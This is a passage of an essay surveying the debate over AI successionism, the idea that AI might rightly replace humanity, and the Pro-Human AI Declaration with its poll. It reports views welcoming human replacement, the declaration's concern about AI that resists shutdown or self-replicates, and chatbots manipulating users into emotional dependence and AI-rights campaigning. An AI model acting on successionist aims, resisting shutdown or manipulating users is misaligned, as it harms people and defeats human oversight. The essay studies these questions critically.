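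Alexander also doubts that people will become part of the successor by merging with AI, as Musk hopes. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program playing alone, but today the human adds nothing. Alexander expects any similar period when a human merged with AI could outperform AI alone to end before the technology for merging exists.

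Alexander then says that he would still object even if a successor met all his conditions. He imagines scientists detecting an alien fleet on its way to kill every human and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes of their own, and they are more advanced than we are. Alexander bets that even Page would agree that we should defeat them if we found a clever way to do it. He says it would be very strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. In his view, the rights to life, liberty and property override any comparison of the two civilisations.

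Williams also imagined benevolent aliens, who conclude that our part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. He thought the right question to ask a human who agreed with them was "Which side are you on?" Alexander's answer should persuade more people, because a right to life doesn't depend on anyone's loyalty and could be enforced by a judge from neither species.

But most successionists don't picture an invasion. Machines could displace people lawfully by outbidding them for land and energy, or by being such good company that people stop having children. In Alexander's own happy story, humans may die out because "sexbots were more fun than real relationships". A right not to be killed wouldn't prevent that, and Alexander seems prepared to accept it. He argues that we shouldn't leave such an outcome to chance, and that making a successor we could be proud of takes the same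 work we would need to do before trusting it to decide humanity's fate.

Rights are also a problem for Carson. If a machine met all of Alexander's conditions, it would presumably have a right to liberty too, and then it couldn't be just a tool. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves and suggested regarding some of them as citizens, though not self-driving cars. Carson could reply that we should build only machines that aren't conscious. That would be a good policy, but nobody knows how to check whether a machine is conscious.

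### Chimpanzees and llamas

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery objects even to a peaceful replacement. She compares two scenarios. In one, chimpanzees gradually evolve into humans. In the other, chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees, and take over the planet. She argues that the llamas' world might be as good as the humans' world, but the chimpanzees would still have every reason to prefer evolving into humans.

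Panickssery accepts that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans. She opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, a preference she says is hardwired in her. She wouldn't have her family killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she feels the same about humanity. She would accept very gradual improvement, in which each generation endorses and gives rise to the next. She doesn't object to silicon itself, and might even accept a perfectly accurate simulation in which her family and their descendants lived and evolved at great speed.

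A hardwired preference can still be bad. One of her readers pointed out that people also have a hardwired urge to hurt those who oppose them, and that they do well to restrain it. But that urge makes it harder for people to get almost everything else they want, while the wish for one's children to live and have children of their own harms nobody by itself.

Favouring one's own group can harm people when it turns into hostility to outsiders. White nationalists also describe immigration as "replacement". But immigrants don't sterilise anyone, and existing residents go on living and raising families. In the llama story, nobody on the losing side has descendants.

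Successionists can also argue that AI is our descendant. Sutton calls it our offspring, and language models do learn from what people have written. Patel replied to him that kinship isn't enough, because Nazis were human too, and we would worry about handing power to the next generation if we knew they would be Nazis. Panickssery's chimpanzee example also supports this. Real chimpanzees are our cousins, not our ancestors, and they are now endangered largely because their human relatives took over the planet.

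In Panickssery's account, endorsement matters at least as much as descent, and Sutton's picture lacks it. A chain of small steps could still end in beings as unlike us as any machine. Panickssery responds that she values every creature along the way for its own sake, not merely as a means to whatever comes last, just as she values her children whether or not they produce grandchildren.

She thinks a worthy AI successor would be worth attempting only if humanity were almost certain to die out anyway. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) take a similar position in *Human Extinction and AI*. They hold that humans have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them, but they would consider a successor that could pass on this value if a catastrophe brought humanity close to extinction.

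### Why people might want to believe it

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025), AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit tries to explain why successionism spreads, deliberately setting aside whether it is true. He begins by arguing that most people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, yet work to speed it up. Since almost everyone wants to see themselves as a hero, this creates cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Successionism relieves that discomfort because, if humanity's replacement is noble or inevitable, the builders are heroes and on the right side of history.

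Kulveit thinks that people put these ideologies together from existing ideas, such as disgust at human cruelty, the campaign against speciesism, and the notion that AIs are our children. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children" in the 1980s, long before anyone had to feel guilty about building a dangerous one, so dissonance can't explain why he thought of the idea. But if people draw on existing ideas, dissonance might still explain why this one appeals to more of them now.

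The account is plausible, but Kulveit presents no data for it. He expects the discomfort to be greatest among people close to advanced AI, either in time or in their social circles. Researchers could test whether successionism is more common among these people, though it could also be more common if people who already like the idea are more likely to take jobs in AI.

If Kulveit is right and many AI researchers accept succession because it eases their consciences, their agreement is little evidence that succession would be good. But his account can't show that successionism is false, because people often believe true things for comforting reasons. A patient, for example, may trust a correct diagnosis because it is a relief. Opponents of succession therefore still need to answer Sutton's and Faggella's arguments.

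The same method can be used against Kulveit's own side, since people who warn of disaster also get to feel like heroes. A commenter on his essay complained that he was psychologising his opponents before responding to their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar essay about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he has some of the same concerns about the "doom memeplex", the cluster of ideas around AI catastrophe, and has notes for an essay on it.

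Kulveit offers some direct arguments in an appendix. His best is that successionists defend a modest claim, that some kind of handover might someday be desirable, and then act as if they had defended a much bolder one, that the handovers we are likely to get would be good. A wiser humanity might choose a successor after long reflection, which would be very different from companies racing one another into a handover. Kulveit also warns against taking an AI's persuasiveness as a sign of its moral worth. Some versions of ChatGPT have already persuaded users to depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights, even though those versions had made no evident progress in moral philosophy.

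### How many people believe it?

In Price's essay, Jaron Lanier, a founding figure in virtual reality, described a feeling among AI researchers that people who favour humans over AI have caught a "reprehensible mind virus". According to Landymore, Lanier said that only a small number of people hold this belief, but that they are "positioned in stations of great influence". Lanier knows the industry well, but this is an insider's impression, and nobody seems to have counted how many people hold the belief. The best-known advocates of succession only partly support his claim about influence. Landymore notes that Sutton doesn't run a big technology company or design its models, and Faggella is a market researcher. Page, however, holds a large share of the votes in Google's parent company, though he gave up managing it in 2019.

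The only figures come from Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. AI Frontiers reports his estimates that about 5% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be fitter to survive, and about 10% because AI will be morally superior. If the groups don't overlap, that is roughly one AI professional in seven, which is more than Lanier's "small" suggests, but AI Frontiers doesn't explain how Critch reached his estimates. Panickssery believes that a large fraction of the AI safety community would endorse replacement by a sufficiently good AI, and Émile Torres, in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, calls such views "fairly widespread" in Silicon Valley.

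*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer to one version of the question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, from 1,321 researchers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). These answers don't measure support for successionism, because a researcher who dreads extinction and one who would welcome it could both have answered 5%. To measure that support, a survey would have to ask whether respondents would accept that outcome, and under what conditions.

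It would also have to be anonymous, because people who share Michael Druggan's views have a reason to keep quiet. AI Frontiers reports that he announced he no longer worked at xAI because of posts about his "stance on AI philosophy".

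## The Pro-Human AI Declaration and the dispute over who is pro-human

Since March 2026, hundreds of people who want AI to stay under human control have signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles for building and governing AI. Their signatures make them easier to count than the people who would accept succession, for whom there is no reliable figure.

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit Tegmark co-founded, brought together drafters from groups as far apart as the Progressive Democrats of America, the Congress of Christian Leaders and a national teachers' union. They wrote the text over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The institute's copy is dated 26–28 January. The institute announced the declaration on 4 March in a press release by Hardin (2026), *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. According to Ground News' *Future of Life Institute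 Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*, Emilia Javorsky of the institute said the organisers had deliberately left out industry leaders such as Sam Altman and Musk, a former donor to the institute.

The declaration's first signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, along with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. By early December 2026, 908 individuals and 313 organisations had signed. The individuals include at least one AI industry leader, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later ran Microsoft's AI division. The number of organisations is less impressive than it looks. An earlier list included the travel site Travel Lemming alongside the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and listed the Transparency Coalition and the Human Line Project twice each.

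The signatories want humans to be able to override powerful AI systems and promptly shut them down. They would forbid companies to design AI that can copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. They would also prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the idea. Even if that ban were lifted, humans would have to remain in control of any superintelligence that companies built.

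### Two kinds of replacement

Only one sentence in the declaration refers directly to succession: "An influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself." It follows a warning about a "race to replace" people as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs and decision-making roles. Most of the principles are about children, privacy, monopolies and company liability. The declaration calls for companies to test chatbots before release, as drugs are tested, for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts. It also calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm.

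"Replacement" in the declaration therefore covers both workers losing their jobs to software and humans dying out and leaving the planet to machines. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the technology arm of the main American union federation, is concerned with the first. In a supplementary statement it supported the "spirit" of the principles and called work "an essential element of human dignity". Its eight policy demands include stronger labour rights, copyright protection and a say for workers in AI research, but none is about the survival of the species.

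The drafters have a reason to combine the two besides wanting unions to sign. People with no economic role and no part in decisions would have little leverage if a person or machine concluded that they cost too much to keep. Sutton describes much the same path when he forecasts that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. Even so, a signature reveals little about a person's view of succession, since a teacher might sign because she wants labels on AI-generated content.

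The "No AI Personhood" principle would do the most to stop a worthy successor. It would deny AI systems legal personhood and bar developers from designing systems "such that they deserve personhood". Faggella's successor would deserve it almost by definition, so developers would not be allowed to build it. Carson could have given much the same reply. But the ban on legal personhood has no exceptions. If a company broke the design rule and built a machine that deserved personhood, the machine would still be denied it, even though the company was at fault.

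### The campaign and the poll

The declaration's site invites organisations and prominent individuals to sign. Ekō, a group that runs online petitions, collects signatures from everyone else. Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) opens by naming its opponents, "Billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman", who it says are racing to "conquer AI first". The campaigners say AI should "enrich humanity, not wipe us out". A companion page, *Say No To Reckless AI*, asks people to agree that "Humanity shouldn't adapt to artificial intelligence, artificial intelligence should adapt to humanity." Many people could agree with that without having heard of successionism.

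The Future of Life Institute has also paid for a poll. It surveyed 1,004 likely US voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026, after the New Orleans meeting and before the declaration's release. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) gives these results:

| Statement closer to the declaration | Opposing statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
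| AI serves people and doesn't replace them; humans stay in charge; children, relationships and privacy get protection; companies answer for harms | AI progress moves fast without heavy rules; safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing; markets decide | 80% to 10% |
| AI stays under human control, and people decide what to delegate and can stop it | AI gets more independence, for speed and scale | 77% to 11% |
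| AI should not replace meaningful relationships, and children need extra protection | AI may act as tutor, coach or companion if users want | 73% to 15% |
| AI builders are responsible for harms, under clear safety standards | Accountability covers only real negligence and fraud | 72% to 15% |
| Society prevents AI monopolies and shares the benefits broadly | Concentration is natural, and policy shouldn't punish size | 69% to 16% |

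On the first pair of statements, 89% of Kamala Harris's voters and 73% of Trump's chose the one closer to the declaration. The poll also found that 69% of respondents agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and strong public support, while 9% disagreed.

The margin of error is 4.7 percentage points, far too small to explain gaps like these, but the wording is a bigger problem. The first statement combines so many good things that a parent worried only about chatbots might choose it, and the alternative would appeal mainly to people who already dislike regulation. The superintelligence question had no opposing statement, and people tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. The results are good evidence that American voters want AI companies regulated, but weaker evidence that they would still support a ban on superintelligence after hearing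 about the ban's possible downsides.

None of the reported results is about whether humanity should give way to AI or whether people should alter themselves. Émile Torres writes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that approximately all of the world's 8.3 billion people don't want superintelligence or digital posthumans to take over. That may be close to the truth, but nobody has surveyed the world's population on the question.

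### Remaining human, or changing well

The drafters object to "altering" humanity, but none of their 33 principles sets a limit on how much alteration is acceptable. Some signatories would allow little. In the press release, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families".

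In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter on Church teaching, Pope Leo XIV answers that human dignity calls us to remain human. According to the Vatican's notice of its publication on 25 May, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), the letter is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May, 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, a letter on the condition of industrial workers. The choice of date suggests that the pope, like the declaration's drafters, connects what happens to people with what happens to their work.

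Catholics believe that God made every person in his own image. On that view dignity doesn't depend on ability, so a more intelligent machine has no greater claim to it than a human does. This gives Leo a reason, which Rushkoff lacked, why inherent value belongs to humans in particular. It will persuade only people who share the belief, although others can reach the same conclusion from different premises. "Remain human" also needs interpreting. The Church runs hospitals and accepts pacemakers, so it has to distinguish healing from enhancement. Vaccines make that distinction harder to draw, because they give healthy people a protection that nobody is born with.

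Sigal Samuel, whose criticism of successionism drew on Bernard Williams, proposes a new humanism that starts from the fact that humans have always changed. She thinks people should accept technology that widens the range of lives they can lead and refuse technology that narrows it. A brain implant that lets a paralysed woman write again easily passes this test, but the same device would fail if every employer expected its staff to have one.

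That example shows what is good about Samuel's test and why it would be hard to apply. The effect of a technology depends on how many other people adopt it, which nobody knows at the start. Smartphones gave people new ways to live, then became difficult to live without. Her test does rule out a successor that leaves no humans, because there would be no human lives to choose from. A successionist could reply that digital minds would have a far wider range of lives than we do. That reply works only if digital minds count as people, and much of the quarrel between Torres and the transhumanists is about who counts as a person.

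### Torres's two steps

Torres thinks the debate about AI successionism is too narrow. In "A Pro-Human Manifesto, Part 1", and more briefly in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres uses "pro-extinctionism" for any view that accepts or welcomes the end of *Homo sapiens*, whatever takes its place. AI successionists would build new minds from scratch, which would displace us "like an invasive species". Many others in Silicon Valley reject that and hope to become posthuman themselves by redesigning their bodies or uploading their minds. A posthuman is a being, descended from or made by humans, whose abilities go far beyond any present human's. Torres considers both groups pro-extinctionists who disagree about the method.

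Torres breaks the programme into two steps. First, people create or become a posthuman species, and then the posthumans replace humanity. Supporters of what Torres calls the "replacement view" want both steps. The philosopher Derek Shiller, for example, has argued that if we can make artificial creatures with better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction so that they can have the planet's resources. Supporters of the "coexistence view" want posthumans and humans to live side by side. Torres believes this is "totally implausible", because humans would be obsolete and would keep using resources that posthumans thought they could put to better use.

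Altman is one of Torres's examples. He has said that people will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and he signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain digitised if he dies too soon. Neither fact shows that he wants everyone else to die. Torres admits that another example, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, would probably never say publicly that our species *should* die out. Torres's argument relies instead on what is likely to happen once posthumans are in charge. But someone can risk an outcome without wanting it. If Altman's plan would end humanity against his wishes, he is reckless rather than "pro-extinctionist".

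The prediction might still be right. Uselessness alone doesn't doom anyone, since people keep cats that catch no mice and support parents who will never work again. But people have also wiped out animals they had nothing against because they wanted the land. How posthumans treated humans would depend on what they cared about and whether anyone could stop them. Some transhumanists give Torres reason to worry about what posthumans would care about. Torres quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warning that AI could kill everyone, wondering whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around.

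The argument about resources is strongest in the early years, because posthumans would start out on Earth, where land and electricity are scarce. A very small share of the cosmos, as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, might be plenty for humans later on, but they would have to survive the early years to receive it.

Torres's own distinction between the two groups also weakens the prediction. Unlike an AI built from scratch, a newly uploaded Altman would have relatives and friends who were still ordinary humans, and he would have reason to want them alive. So the argument is weakest against the transhumanists it is aimed at. Family feeling would fade over the generations, though, and one ruthless faction might be enough to override it. Anyone who promises coexistence should be able to say what would protect humans a thousand years from now, and Torres is right to press for an answer. Without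 one, extinction is a serious risk of the transhumanist plan, but the argument doesn't justify Torres's claim that our species would "obviously" die out.

Musk made Torres's case against him easier in October 2026, when he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", his old phrase for humanity. The AI critic Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines". In *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics* (2026), Torres finds the post ironic, given Musk's quarrel with Page, and says that Musk now seems to share the view that we should accept our own replacement. Musk doesn't say in the post that humans should disappear, but he judges humanity's success entirely by what becomes of the machines, which is an odd standard for a humanist.

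Other cases fit less well. With the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru, Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism (a movement to do the most good with limited resources) and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. Torres's *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026) describes them as Silicon Valley's dominant worldview and says Torres shared it from 2009 to 2019. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* asks whether the label "actually tell[s] us anything". The label is a poor guide to who signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The signatories include Effective Altruism Estonia and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

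Torres could answer that such people oppose the present race only because they want a safer route to the same posthuman future, which is probably true of some of them. Scott Alexander, whom Torres also counts as a pro-extinctionist, wants to give scientists time to make superintelligence safe, and has written that banning it forever would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". But the declaration's ban isn't permanent, so Alexander could support it as written. He also says he would fight a superior species that came to take the Earth by force.

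### Would our descendants still be humanity?

In June 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Torres (2025) recounts in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that Thiel hesitated, said he didn't know, and after more prompting said yes. Thiel then said he hoped people would one day transform their hearts, minds and entire bodies.

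Thiel's answers look contradictory only if "the human race" means *Homo sapiens* as it is now. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, philosophers who write about human extinction, use "humanity" to include our posthuman descendants, provided those descendants have capacities such as consciousness. Ord writes that "forever preserving humanity as it now is may also squander our legacy". On this usage, our species could end without humanity going extinct.

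In Truthdig, Torres calls this redefinition "very sneaky". The complaint is fair when transhumanists speak to the public, since most people take a warning about human extinction to be about their own species, but it is less fair as a criticism of the idea itself. People don't mourn the earlier species that gradually became ours, and if each generation freely chose modest changes for itself, it would be hard to say who had been wronged.

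The transhumanists have a different problem, because they have to decide what counts as a descendant of humanity. If a descendant must have once been human, or have had human parents, then uploaded people qualify and a machine trained in a data centre doesn't. If anything humans make can be a descendant, Sutton's AI offspring qualify too. "Humanity" would then survive any takeover by conscious machines, even one that involved a massacre, and preventing human extinction would no longer protect any humans. Bostrom and Ord need the narrower definition to distinguish their position from that of the successionists.

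Torres's position also has a time limit, which brings the two sides closer than either admits. Torres defines real humanists as people who oppose posthumans replacing or marginalising our species "within the next few centuries or millennia". Ord is thinking in millions and billions of years and objects to keeping humanity unchanged *forever*, so a person could agree with both. The urgent disagreement is with those who want the change in their own lifetimes, as Thiel and Altman plainly do.

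### The accelerationists' claim

Even people who oppose any restraint on AI call themselves pro-human. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement begun in 2022 whose members want AI developed as fast as possible. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who has adopted the label, writes that the "techno-capital machine", his name for markets and technology working together, "may be the most pro-human thing there is" because it works for us. An issue of the e/acc newsletter answers whether the movement wants to get rid of humans with "We are humans, and we love humans."

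Torres suspects that this is marketing, and quotes a different issue in which the writer says e/acc "isn't human-centric — as long as it's flourishing, consciousness is good". The two issues don't prove that anyone is lying, since people in a loose movement will disagree. Guillaume Verdon, e/acc's founder, has been consistent. When asked in 2022 whether the consciousness he wanted to preserve had to be human, he said no. He later told a podcaster that people naturally favour their family, their tribe and "team human", but that if you care only about your own team, "there's no guarantee that you always win".

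Andreessen's claim is easier to defend, because technology and trade have made most people's lives longer and richer, even if Rushkoff dislikes the market behind them. But it only covers what machines have done so far. The declaration's signatories want an off-switch in case machines stop benefiting people, and a pro-human accelerationist has good reason to want one too.
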